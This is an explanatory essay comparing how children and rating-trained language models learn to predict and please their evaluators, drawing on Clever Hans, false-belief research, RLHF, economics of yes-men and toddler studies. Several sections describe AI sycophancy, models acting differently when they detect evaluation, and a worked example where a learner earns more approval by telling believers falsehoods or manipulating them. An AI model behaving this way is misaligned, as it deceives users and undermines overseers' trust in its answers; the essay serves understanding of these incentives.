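# Incentives to Model the Evaluator in Developing Children and in AI Models Trained on Ratings

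## How children and language models are taught by approval

Children and language models both learn in part from approval. A child speaks or acts, and a parent smiles, praises, frowns or says "what?". A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes an answer, and a person or a program scores it. In both cases the reward depends on the judgment of an evaluator, which may be a parent, a teacher, a user, a paid rater or an automated grader. A learner can earn more approval by doing the task better. Because evaluators have preferences and make mistakes, the learner can also earn more by working out what the evaluator likes, what it will notice and what might change its judgment.

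Developmental psychologists have long studied how children come to understand the adults who judge them. AI researchers began studying the parallel question in the 2020s, after companies started training chatbots on human ratings and the chatbots turned out to flatter their users. A much older case, involving neither a child nor a machine, shows how little a learner needs to know about an evaluator to benefit from that knowledge.

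### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, an elderly mathematics teacher, showed German audiences a horse named Hans that appeared to add, spell, read the calendar and name musical notes. Hans answered by tapping a hoof. Von Osten had spent years teaching him with wooden pins and a counting frame, and rewarded right answers with carrots.

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he tested the horse, mainly by comparing trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. When Hans had to tap out a number printed on a card, he was right in 98% of 42 trials if the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials if nobody could see it. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans had heard both. Hans gave the right sum 3 times in 31. When the men repeated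 each problem after both had learned the sum, Hans was right 29 times in 31.

Tests with large blinders showed that Hans was relying on sight. He answered correctly in 89% of trials when he could see the questioner and in 6% when he could not. He strained and tore at his lines to see the questioner, but as far as Pfungst could tell, he never looked at the cards or objects he was supposed to be reading or counting.

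The signal was tiny. After setting a problem, the questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans started tapping. At the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Von Osten had no idea that he was making these movements. Pfungst then made them on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent over until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20.

Pfungst did not watch the original lessons, but his reconstruction of how Hans learned the signal is persuasive. The pins, balls and number words changed from one problem to the next and meant nothing to a horse. Only von Osten's straightening up stayed constant, and Hans got a carrot when he stopped tapping at that moment. As Hans improved, von Osten grew less tense and his movements became smaller, so Hans came to respond to motions most onlookers could not see. Von Osten thought he was rewarding arithmetic,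 but he was rewarding Hans for paying attention to him.

### Three grades of evaluator model

Hans had what can be called an evaluator model, which is information inside the learner that predicts how an evaluator will judge. His was about as simple as an evaluator model can be, and it differs from two richer kinds.

In cue tracking, the learner responds to a sign that the evaluator gives off at the time, as Hans did. Hans's hoof sometimes wavered in mid-air, and Pfungst concluded from this that Hans never knew in advance which tap would be the last. When the questioner was more than four and a half meters away, Hans got nothing right.

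In verdict prediction, the learner uses the evaluator's past responses to predict how the evaluator will judge a behavior, without needing a sign from the evaluator first. A child who knows that shouting indoors annoys her grandmother can keep quiet before her grandmother looks up. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) describes a network that learned to predict a simulated caregiver's rewards and kept supplying them after the caregiver was gone.

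A learner who can reason about beliefs works out the verdict from what the evaluator knows, wants and believes. A boy who breaks a cup in an empty kitchen expects anger if he has learned only that broken cups make his father angry. If he can also reason about his father's beliefs, he sees that his father won't get angry until he finds the pieces, and may blame the dog.

Experiments can, at least in principle, distinguish learners that track an evaluator's cues, predict verdicts, or reason about the evaluator's beliefs. Hiding the evaluator removes the cues. Changing what the evaluator has seen, while keeping the learner's behavior the same, should change the expectations of a learner that reasons about beliefs but not those of a simple verdict predictor. However, a verdict predictor with enough experience of fathers who were out of the room may also have learned how their verdicts differ.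 This matters a good deal for language models because they have extensive, though entirely secondhand, experience.

A learner can give an evaluator a false belief without having any concept of belief. Hans had the crudest evaluator model of all, yet he convinced his own teacher that he could add. A higher grade of evaluator model therefore does not always make a learner more misleading.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

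Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to predict their behavior from them. Leslie (1994) traces the term to David Premack and Guy Woodruff in 1978. Psychologists usually look for this ability in children with the false-belief test, which checks whether a child understands that another person can believe something untrue.

*Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) describes the classic version of the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. A boy, Maxi, puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. Researchers ask children where Maxi will look for his chocolate when he comes back.

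The correct answer is that Maxi will look in the cupboard, because he doesn't know that his mother has moved the chocolate to the drawer. If she had left it in the cupboard, a child could answer correctly by reporting where the chocolate was, without considering what Maxi believed. The answer shows whether the child is using Maxi's belief or the facts only when the two differ. Many younger children consistently choose the drawer, which suggests that they are predicting Maxi's behavior from where the chocolate actually is rather than guessing. Four- and five-year-olds often pass.

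A child's failure on the false-belief task is harder to interpret than a pass. Bloom and German (2000) point out that the task is difficult even for a child who understands that beliefs can be false. The child must follow two characters through a story, notice what one of them could not have seen, and remember both hiding places. Researchers therefore usually add control questions, such as where the chocolate really is.

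Parents judge what they believe a child has done. A child who understands Maxi's mistake could also understand that a parent's praise or anger can be based on a mistake.

### How a language model is made

Developers train a language model in stages and don't use approval until late in the process. They first pretrain a neural network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, the resulting network has a great deal of knowledge but almost no ability to use it on command. Developers then fine-tune the network on example answers, which teaches it the form of a useful reply.

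Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, sets out the standard procedure. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people compare them and choose the ones they prefer. Because people are too slow and expensive to judge the millions of answers that training requires, developers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. In slightly simplified notation from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), the reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the developers adjust the scores to fit the rule

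P(people prefer A to B) = F(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

where F is a rising curve between 0 and 1. With the common logistic curve, equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means that people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Nothing in the formula refers to truth or quality. If raters tend to prefer confident answers, the scores will favor confidence.

Finally, the developers train the language model to write answers that score well. What they maximize is, roughly, the average score minus a penalty:

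average *r* − β × (distance from the starting model)

The penalty keeps the model from drifting too far as training raises its score, and developers choose the penalty's strength, β. Companies keep collecting comparisons and refitting reward models, so the evaluator changes along with the learner.

The reward model is an evaluator outside the language model that scores its output, whereas an evaluator model, if there is one, is inside the language model and consists of whatever it has absorbed about what scores well. RLHF only strengthens whatever the language model did just before a high score. It does not require the language model to represent a rater's mind, just as von Osten's carrots did not require Hans to represent von Osten's mind.

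Hans had to discover the head jerk from scratch, but a pretrained model has already absorbed countless examples of people flattering, reassuring and agreeing with one another. *What Broke & Why* explains that reinforcement learning reshapes attempts a model already makes and cannot reward one it never makes. Because the model learned these behaviors in pretraining, a reward can strengthen any of them.

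Rewards can also come from sources other than human preference. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes RLHF from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks an answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution to a mathematics problem. For open-ended work, developers can write a rubric that breaks quality into explicit criteria, and another language model judges the output on each one. Any process that scores a model's output, human or automated, is called a grader. Developers often skip preference training for checkable tasks because, according to *What Broke & Why*, learned judges "can be flattered and fooled". A program that compares two numbers can't be flattered, but it can still have gaps that a learner can exploit.

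### Sycophancy, situational awareness and manipulation

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) reported it in all five AI assistants tested, across four kinds of writing task. Some researchers use a narrower definition that is easier to measure. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* defines it as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief. The public learned of the problem in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

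The definition of sycophancy deliberately leaves out motive. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compared the internal activity of an ordinary instruction-trained model with the patterns that accompany different kinds of sycophancy, and found that the model's default state was closer to conflict avoidance than to approval-seeking. This is one result, and the labels are the researchers' own, but it is a good reason to identify sycophancy by what a model does. Children also give in to adults for various reasons.

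Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is, how its developers train it and what situation it is in. Evaluation awareness is the part that concerns whether someone is testing or grading it. The International AI Safety Report found that some models can tell an evaluation from ordinary use and change their behavior accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). A child who behaves well only while the teacher is in the room has something a little like evaluation awareness, but a horse that notices a questioner's posture does not.

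Manipulation is influencing an evaluator's beliefs or choices in ways that bypass or corrupt the evaluator's judgment. A pupil who flatters a teacher into giving a better mark is manipulating the teacher, but one who gets a better mark by pointing out a marking error is not.

### Who has compared models with children

The comparison between teaching children and training machines predates language models. Alan Turing (1950) proposed that, instead of programming an adult mind, engineers should build a simple "child machine" and educate it, partly through rewards and punishments. He described learning as a search for behavior that "will satisfy the teacher", and he expected the teacher to remain largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil. Together, these remarks come close to describing von Osten's predicament, though Turing did not draw that lesson. He did recognize that rewards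 and punishments convey little information. He gave the example of a child who had to learn a poem purely from blows for wrong guesses and would be very sore by the end, so he wanted the machine to take instruction in language as well.

Recent writers have made the comparison more specific. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner describe the annotators who compare model outputs as "acting in a caregiver-like role". The publisher's description of De Kai's *Raising AI*, a book for general readers, calls AIs "attention-seeking children who want your approval", although its examples are the algorithms behind YouTube and Instagram, not chatbots trained on ratings. Hargadon's *Programmed for Approval* (2026) makes the strongest comparison. He argues that children spend years learning which answers please the adults and other children around them, and come to give those answers. Comparing this with how models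 are trained, he writes, "The timescale is different. The mechanism is the same." He acknowledges, however, that people have hunger, anger and other drives that sometimes override the wish for approval, and that models lack these drives.

Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, pretrained small language models on recorded speech to children, fitted reward models to real caregivers' responses, and then trained the language models on those rewards. What the models learned depended heavily on which kind of caregiver response served as the reward. When the reward was based on the caregiver's reuse of the child's sentence structure, the chance that a generated sentence was grammatical rose by 6 to 8 percentage points. When it was based on warmth, as in "that's amazing!", that chance fell by 3 to 4 points and the sentences got longer.

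The models were tiny, and none of the caregiver rewards reliably improved scores on standard grammar tests, so the study provides little evidence about how children acquire grammar. It does show, using real caregivers' responses and a learner with no theory of mind, that training on approval produces whatever behavior happens to correlate with approval.

Hargadon's "mechanism" combines several things that could occur separately. Children and models might share an incentive, a way of learning, or something like a motive. The incentive is the easiest to defend because it requires only a reward that follows a verdict, and a verdict that can differ from what the evaluator actually wanted. Hans, who was rewarded with carrots, met that condition. Whether the incentive is enough to move a learner from reading cues to reasoning about beliefs, and what the learner then does with that knowledge, are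 empirical questions. A child who understands her teacher well may flatter him, but she may also just learn faster.

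## Why predicting the evaluator pays

An evaluator's mistakes change what earns a reward. A teacher who has the wrong date for a battle takes a mark off a pupil who gives the right one. A pupil who knows about the mistake can give the teacher's wrong date on purpose. She can also answer as she would have anyway, so knowing about the mistake can't lower the best mark she can get, and it may raise it.

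The pupil's position is a special case of a theorem in decision theory about the value of information.

### Information about an evaluator

The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back through Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) and a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. These writers asked why people should prefer decisions based on more evidence. Their answer also applies to a learner whose evidence is about an evaluator.

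Say the learner chooses a behavior *a* and meets an evaluator of type *t*. The type covers anything about the evaluator that affects the verdict, such as a belief, a taste or a blind spot. Write *r*(*a*, *t*) for the average approval that the behavior earns from that type. A learner that knows only how common each type is has to pick one behavior for everybody, and the most it can earn is

uninformed = max over *a* of Σ(*t*) P(*t*) *r*(*a*, *t*)

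Now let the learner see a sign *s* before it acts, such as a frown or a phrase in the question. It can pick a different behavior for each sign, and the most it can earn is

informed = Σ(*s*) max over *a* of Σ(*t*) P(*s*, *t*) *r*(*a*, *t*)

where P(*s*, *t*) is the chance of meeting that sign and that type together. Adding P(*s*, *t*) over all the signs gives back P(*t*), so the uninformed total is also

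uninformed = max over *a* of Σ(*s*) Σ(*t*) P(*s*, *t*) *r*(*a*, *t*)

The two totals now differ only in the order of two operations, as Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge*. The uninformed learner adds up over the signs and then picks the best behavior, while the informed learner picks the best behavior for each sign and then adds up. The informed learner can't do worse, because it can pick the same behavior for every sign, and it does strictly better unless one behavior is best for all of them.

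Information about the evaluator is useful only if the best behavior depends on who is judging. Neither differences between evaluators nor errors in their judgments guarantee this. A strict teacher and a lenient one may give different marks but still rank the same essay first. If every rater makes the same mistake, a learner can exploit it with a fixed habit without telling raters apart, although it still has to find out which habit earns high ratings.

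The learner also needs a sign it can both notice and act on. Skyrms notes that Good's proof assumes a decision-maker who will draw the right conclusion from the evidence and act on it. One of his counterexamples is a compulsive loser who reasons perfectly and then chooses the worst option. A small child who sees her grandmother frown but can't stop shouting has a milder form of the same problem.

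Finally, looking must use no resources and must leave the situation unchanged. Skyrms illustrates the point with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, so it is useless when he needs it. Investigating an evaluator can also change how the evaluator behaves. A teacher who realizes that a pupil is trying to find out her opinion may start marking down every answer that agrees with it, and the approval rates the pupil was counting on would no longer hold.

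Even when all these conditions hold, the theorem concerns only the learner's reward. The evaluator may be worse off, like the teacher whose pupil now repeats her wrong date.

### A worked example

Made-up numbers show how large the gain can be and how good the learner's information has to be. Half of the evaluators believe a certain false claim, and the learner knows that it is false. When the claim comes up, the learner can agree with it or correct it, and evaluators approve at these rates:

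| Evaluator | Learner agrees | Learner corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the claim | 80% | 50% |
| Knows it is false | 10% | 90% |

A learner that can't tell the evaluators apart should correct everybody, because that earns approval 70% of the time (the average of 50% and 90%), while agreeing with everybody earns it only 45% of the time.

A learner that knows what each evaluator believes can agree with those who believe the claim and correct it for the rest. Its approval rate rises by 15 points to 85%, the average of 80% and 90%, but half of its answers are now false. Anyone who watched only the approval rate would conclude that the learner had improved.

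Usually a learner has only a clue to what the evaluator believes. Suppose that the clue is right with probability *q* for believers and non-believers alike. Agreeing with a real believer gains 30 points over correcting him. Agreeing by mistake with someone who knows better loses 80. When the clue points to a believer, agreement therefore pays only if

0.3*q* > 0.8(1 − *q*)

which means that *q* must exceed 8/11, or about 73%. A learner that followed a 60% accurate clue would earn 63%, less than it gets by ignoring the clue and telling everyone the truth. With a 90% accurate clue it would earn 79.5%. A crude evaluator model can thus be worth nothing at all here, and honesty is the best policy for a learner that isn't good enough at reading people.

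However, the 73% applies to each encounter, not to the learner's overall skill. If one believer in ten states the belief outright, and nobody else does, a learner can raise its approval from 70% to 71.5% by agreeing with those few and correcting everyone else. The gain is small, but the learner can get it by responding to a phrase, without any insight into anyone's mind.

The same fraction is the threshold when the learner has no clue about individual evaluators and the share of believers varies. Once believers make up more than 8/11 of the evaluators, agreeing with everybody beats correcting everybody. The learner can then flatter its audience without knowing anything about individuals, and studying them helps it spot the minority who would rather hear the truth.

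The incentive to say false things also depends on how often believers approve of being corrected. If they approved more than 80% of the time, correction would be the best answer to give everyone, and knowing who believed what would bring no more approval. An auditor can have a similar effect. If she withdraws the approval whenever she catches a false answer, agreeing with a believer gets less approval than correcting them once she catches more than three in eight false answers.

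### Teaching and manipulating the evaluator

So far the evaluators' beliefs have stayed fixed, but an answer can change them. Let a correction win a believer over with probability *p*. A believer who has come round approves 90% of the time, like anyone else who knows the truth, and one who hasn't approves 50% of the time as before. Correcting a believer now earns

0.9*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.4*p*

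which beats the 80% from flattery when *p* is above 75%. A learner that persuades every believer earns 90% overall, more than the best flatterer, and all of its answers are true.

Changing someone's mind three times in four is hard, but the required success rate falls if the same evaluator will return to the same claim. Over *n* encounters, a learner that tries one correction, and goes back to agreeing if it fails, does better than one that always flatters when *p* exceeds 3/(3 + *n*). That threshold is 50% for three encounters and about 23% for ten. A parent or a regular user may therefore be worth educating even when a rater who scores a single reply is not.

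Honest persuasion increases the learner's approval here because evaluators who know the truth approve more often than those who believe the false claim. If believers approved of agreement 95% of the time, the learner would do best with an audience of believers. Trying to talk an informed evaluator into the false claim would then increase expected approval if the attempt worked more than about 94% of the time. An incentive to influence an evaluator therefore favors whatever beliefs lead to approval. The learner can instill those beliefs by teaching or by manipulation, and the choice between them affects its expected approval only through how well each works.

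*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives formal definitions that distinguish knowing an evaluator's belief from changing it. The paper represents a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, where one point is the learner's decision and another is its reward. A variable has value of information if the learner could get more reward by observing it before deciding. This definition applies only to variables that the decision doesn't affect, such as what the evaluator believed beforehand.

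Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive to describe when a learner has an incentive to influence a variable X. The definition compares the reward the learner expects under an optimal policy with the reward it would expect if X took the value it would have had under a different decision, while everything that doesn't pass through X stayed the same. If the two differ for every optimal policy, the learner has an incentive to control X. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through X, to the reward. If a flattering answer leaves a believer more convinced, but that conviction has no effect on the learner's reward, the change is a side effect and the learner has no incentive to cause it.

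Everitt and colleagues' main example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system has an incentive to change opinions, perhaps by stirring up emotions that make clicks easier to predict. They propose instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that nothing the system does to the real user affects its reward.

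A reward model in RLHF resembles this remedy, because the answers it scores can't change a rater's mind. But raters did read the earlier answers it was fitted to, and if a persuasive wrong answer won them over, its scores already reflect that. Everitt and colleagues warn of the same problem in their own proposal, which works only if the predictions leave out the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. A reward model also doesn't remove the advantage of agreeing with what raters already believed.

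### Parents, offspring and animal signals

In *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974), Robert Trivers applied a version of this argument to young animals and their parents, including humans. Suppose another week of nursing raises an infant's expected reproductive success by *B* and lowers a future full sibling's by *C*. The mother is equally related to both, so natural selection favors mothers who stop once *C* exceeds *B*. The infant is twice as closely related to itself as to the sibling, so selection favors infants that try to keep nursing until *C* exceeds 2*B*, which puts them in conflict with their mothers while *C* is between *B* and 2*B*.

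Because an infant can't take milk by force, Trivers argued, it has to rely on psychological tactics. He thought it had an advantage, since it knows how hungry it is and its mother has to judge from its behavior. Crying is a useful sign of hunger, so she responds to it. An infant that cries harder than its hunger warrants then gets more milk, and selection favors mothers who discount the crying. Trivers also expected parents to encourage more generosity toward siblings than selection favors in the child.

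The argument gives a good reason to expect some exaggeration, but it doesn't predict how much. Two decades later, a review by Godfray (1995), *Evolutionary theory of parent-offspring conflict*, found it unclear how the genetic conflict appears in behavior, and reported widespread dissatisfaction that the theory had produced so few testable predictions. Godfray was more hopeful about newer models that predicted how a conflict would be resolved and not just how large it could be.

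John Krebs and Richard Dawkins extended the idea from families to animal signals in general. Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, explains their account with two dogs. A dog that sees another's bared teeth can predict an attack and run away. Krebs and Dawkins call this mind-reading, though the dog needs no concept of a mind and only has to notice a sign of what the other will do next. Once dogs run from bared teeth, a dog too weak to fight can scare off a rival by baring its own, which Krebs and Dawkins call manipulation. They expected an arms race in which signals became more extravagant as receivers became harder to impress.

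An animal that reads signs can be fooled by them. Krebs and Dawkins (1984), in *Animal signals*, write that an animal's attention to a would-be manipulator gives the manipulator "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system". They think manipulation often but not always depends on mind-reading. Evaluators also read signs. A rater who can't check an answer may judge it by its confident tone or its length. Learners can read signs too, as Clever Hans did. Evaluators can therefore come under pressure to look for signs of quality, and learners to look for signs of what evaluators want.

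Krebs and Dawkins also saw that the two animals' interests may coincide, as when a pack hunter calls for help with large prey and the others are willing to respond. In such cases they expected signals to evolve to take as little effort as possible while still being detectable, and called them "conspiratorial whispers".

Noble's formal models supported only part of the argument. In his simplest game, one player sees whether a hidden state, such as the presence of food, is high or low, and can send a signal at a cost. The other player can't see the state and can respond, also at a cost. A response affects both players' payoffs only if the state is high. Signaling evolved only when both players stood to gain from it, and costly arms races didn't evolve. In a richer simulation, signals became less costly as the players' common interest became clearer, much as Krebs and Dawkins had predicted.

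Noble's receivers can limit manipulation by no longer responding when it stops benefiting them. A user who keeps getting bad advice can also stop listening. This defense is weaker when the evaluator isn't harmed by being wrong. A rater who prefers a flattering false answer usually won't learn that it was false, and will judge the next one the same way.

### Yes men

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993), an economics paper, shows that employees also have reason to conform to a supervisor's opinion when the firm judges their work subjectively. In this account, the desire to conform comes from the firm's need to get employees to put in effort, so it can arise even if the supervisor doesn't enjoy flattery.

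*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the mechanism. A boss wants to know some number X, such as the best setting for a machine. The harder an employee works to estimate X, the more accurate his estimate becomes. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever find out the true value, she can reward hard work only by paying the employee more when his estimate is close to hers. This encourages effort, since both estimates tend to be near X, but it also gives the employee a reason to find out what the boss thinks.

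Suppose that the employee's estimate of X has an expected squared error of 1, the boss's has an expected squared error of 4, and the errors are independent. If he reports his estimate honestly, the expected squared gap between their figures is 5. Then he overhears a remark that indicates the boss's figure with an expected squared error of 5, independent of the other errors. With no other information, his best guess at her figure is now halfway between the remark and his own estimate. Reporting that midpoint cuts the expected squared gap from 5 to 2.5, so he earns more. The boss wanted an accurate estimate of X, but she pays him more for a report whose expected squared error as an estimate of X has risen from 1 to 2.5.

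Overcoming Bias objects that real bosses don't behave as the model implies. A boss who wanted independent estimates would hide her opinion until the last moment, but bosses surrounded by yes men tend to make their views known. The post suggests that they do this to display dominance, or because their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Chatbot users reveal their opinions for more innocent reasons, as when someone who thinks the answer is 12 asks whether 12 is right.

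Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay in order to keep its employees honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) reply in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, gets the employee both to work hard and to report truthfully. If they are right, yes men result from how the firm sets rewards and are not an unavoidable effect of subjective judgment. In Nyman and Cummins's *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, where employees compete for promotion, conformity appears when the supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little information arrives later to show who was right.

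Giving the learner the same goals as the evaluator may not avoid the problem. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), an adviser agrees with the decision-maker about which project is best and differs only in giving no weight to what she would gain by rejecting them all. This small difference is enough for him to steer her toward projects that look better, even in some cases where both would be happier with another one.

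Modeling the evaluator can lead a learner to disagree as well as agree. In *Yes-Men and No-Men*, Kim and Ryu describe a person who alone knows how accurate his information is, and who may disobey an instruction so that others will think he is capable. When evaluators admire independence, a learner can win approval by contradicting them. This is no more honest than a yes-man's agreement, but a test for flattery that counts only agreement would miss it.

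### What an incentive leaves open

These arguments all show that a learner would get more reward if it knew more about its evaluator and used that knowledge, but not that any particular learner will acquire it. Everitt and colleagues add that their diagrams can't rank incentives by strength, so even a proof that a learner would gain by influencing its evaluator doesn't show whether the gain is large enough to matter.

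The worked example shows how a learner could miss the higher-scoring policy. If it starts out agreeing or correcting at random, regardless of who is judging, agreement scores 45% and correction 70%, so rewards will push it toward correcting everybody. To discover that believers like agreement, it must sometimes agree with them and already be able to vary its behavior with some sign of what they believe. Once it corrects everyone, it no longer agrees with believers and so can't learn that doing so would score higher.

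A learner can come to predict its evaluator without wanting approval. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, has argued that reward strengthens some of a model's computations over others without necessarily becoming the model's goal. Trivers, Krebs and Dawkins didn't have to explain how an individual learns what benefits it, because natural selection can favor a manipulative cry over many generations without any infant working out why it succeeds. A child has only her own few years of experience and the abilities she has developed so far. A two-year-old who has broken a cup would benefit from knowing what her father has seen, but that doesn't give her the ability to work it out.

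## What young children know about how adults judge them

Toddlers who can't yet work out what an adult has seen can still watch the adult's face. By about age two, some children behave differently depending on whether an adult is looking and what that adult seemed to like a minute earlier. At three and four, children begin to correct people who have too low an opinion of them. They can't predict what another child will do to look good until about six.

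### A robot and two remote controls

Sara Botto and Philippe Rochat, psychologists at Emory University, looked for the earliest signs that children care how others evaluate them. *Infant's Emerging Sensitivity to Others' Evaluation* (Botto, 2016) describes an early version of their experiment. An experimenter pressed a remote control that made a toy robot twirl, beep and flash. She said "Isn't that great?" and put the remote within reach of a child between 14 and 24 months old. For one 30-second period she watched the child with a neutral expression, and for another she turned sideways and pretended to read a magazine.

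Botto also tested whether the children recognized themselves in a mirror, by secretly sticking a note to each child's forehead and seeing whether the child reached for it. Of the 49 children, those who passed pressed the button more when the experimenter was reading than when she was watching, while being watched made no difference for those who failed. But the children who passed were older, and some may simply have been shy.

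In a follow-up, Botto gave 31 children of about 20 months a choice of two remotes. The experimenter had said "Isn't that great?" when the robot responded to one remote and "Oh no!" when it responded to the other. The children favored the approved remote more when she was watching. Another 20 children heard "Oh wow!" for both remotes, and being watched didn't affect what they pressed. Shyness can't easily explain the effect of being watched in the first group, because a shy child should hold back from both remotes.

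Botto and Rochat published four experiments of this kind in 2018. Toddlers tended to press the approved remote while the adult watched and the other when she had turned away. Botto argues that they weren't afraid of punishment, since nobody scolded them for pressing the disapproved remote and a frightened child would have avoided it altogether. This argument isn't quite decisive, because a toddler who is scolded at home only when caught also has good reason to wait until nobody is looking.

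Botto (2020), in *Emergence and Cognitive Correlates of Evaluative Audience Perception*, then asked what a child needs to behave this way. She tested 59 children aged 14 to 27 months for a concept of themselves, some understanding of what other people want, and a sensitivity to norms. One test of this sensitivity was whether a child would copy a pointless action, such as banging a toy kaleidoscope on the table before looking through it. Only the children who showed all three abilities changed their behavior in the expected way. When the experimenter was watching, they pressed the approved remote 4.6 times on average and the disapproved one fewer than twice. When her back was turned, they pressed the disapproved remote 5 times and the approved one fewer than twice. Neither age nor skill at finding a hidden toy predicted the effect.

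However, the group that showed all three abilities seems to have contained only ten children. In the whole sample, 34 of 59 children, not far above half, pressed the disapproved remote more when the experimenter wasn't watching.

Botto's standard for theory of mind was also modest. A child could meet it by handing over a toy pig that the experimenter had pointed to, or by giving her the toy food she had said she liked instead of the child's own favorite. Neither requires the child to understand that the experimenter could be wrong. A toddler could play the robot game the way these children did by remembering which remote got an "Oh no!" and checking which way the adult was facing. That toddler would be making a simple prediction of the adult's verdict and using a cue, which is more than Clever Hans managed, but wouldn't need a theory of the adult's beliefs.

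### When children understand that people can be wrong

Researchers disagree about whether toddlers understand false beliefs. Some experiments measured where infants look instead of asking them questions, and a few reported signs of understanding as early as 15 months. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers’ social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, calls the evidence on toddlers "fragile at best". Woo suggests that the design of the tests may be part of the reason. Most show a stranger looking for an object, and even adults rarely have reason to care where a stranger thinks an object is. Beliefs matter more when we judge how people treat each other. Throwing away a bag with someone's lunch in it is cruel if you know the lunch is there, but an honest mistake if you think the bag is empty.

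The evidence on older children is much firmer. Wellman and colleagues combined 178 studies of false-belief tests and found that preschoolers' scores rose with age from below chance to above it. Some changes to the tests improved children's scores, but the shift with age remained. This counts against the view of some psychologists that three-year-olds already understand beliefs and fail only because the tests are too demanding. If that were right, simpler tests should have removed the age difference.

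Wellman and colleagues explained 55% of the variation in performance with a model that included age, country and four features of the task, such as whether someone had moved the object to trick the character. The unexplained 45% is a good reason not to treat age four as the point at which children acquire a theory of mind.

In these tests, children work out what a character thinks about an object. A child being judged has to work out what someone thinks about her. This could be harder, because she can't check whether she is good at drawing the way she can check where an object is hidden, or easier, because she may care much more about the answer than about where Maxi will look for his chocolate.

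### Waiting for a treat

In the marshmallow test, a child can have one treat now or two if she waits. Psychologists have long used it to measure self-control, but how long a child waits also depends on how likely she thinks the adult is to bring the second treat. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions*, children waited an average of 734 seconds out of a possible 900 under ordinary conditions. When the adult had previously failed to keep commitments, the average fell to 535 seconds in one version and 394 in another.

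Fengling Ma, Gail Heyman and colleagues investigated whether children also consider what other people will think of them for waiting. *Delay of Gratification as Reputation Management* (2020) reports two experiments, one with stickers and one with cookies, with a total of 273 three- and four-year-olds in China. Some children got the standard instructions, some were told that their teacher would find out how long they had waited, and some were told that a classmate would.

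Children waited longer when a classmate would find out how long they had waited than under the standard instructions, and longest when their teacher would find out. Kiderra, in an article from the University of California, San Diego, where Heyman works, reports that expecting the teacher to find out nearly doubled the waiting time. This effect was about twice as large as the effect of expecting a classmate to find out. Nobody had told the children that waiting was good, so they had to work out what the teacher would approve of.

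Katz, Kushnir and Tomasello (2023) point out that the children may have been hoping for a reward from their teacher rather than protecting their reputation, but add that the children still knew what other people valued and took into account who would find out. Whether children expect a prize or admiration, they are predicting how someone will judge them.

In 2023 Ma, Heyman and colleagues published three more experiments, with 210 preschoolers in China. A researcher gave each child one sticker or cookie and promised more if the child waited 15 minutes for a box with a timer to open. Then she left the room. Some children believed that they could leave early without her knowing, while others had to ring a bell to tell her that they wanted to go. The Association for Psychological Science's *Children Motivated to Earn Social Approval Over Treats, Study Suggests* gives the share of children who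 waited the full time:

| What the child expected | Stickers | Cookies |
|---|---|---|
| One more treat, and the researcher won't know if I leave | 10% | 10% |
| Three more treats, and the researcher won't know if I leave | 33% | 13% |
| One more treat, and I must ring a bell to leave | 40% | 43% |

Having to ring a bell might make a child wait for reasons unrelated to approval, so the last experiment had no bell. The researcher said she would be outside the door, ready to walk the child back to class. Half of the children waited for a second sticker.

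The Association for Psychological Science concludes that social rewards seemed to matter more to the children than physical ones. The cookie results support this better than the sticker results do. If the researchers divided the 210 children evenly among the seven conditions, each condition had 30, and every percentage corresponds to a whole number of children. With stickers, 12 children would then have waited when they had to ring the bell and 10 for the larger prize, a difference of only two. With cookies, 13 would have waited when they had to ring the bell and 4 for the larger prize.

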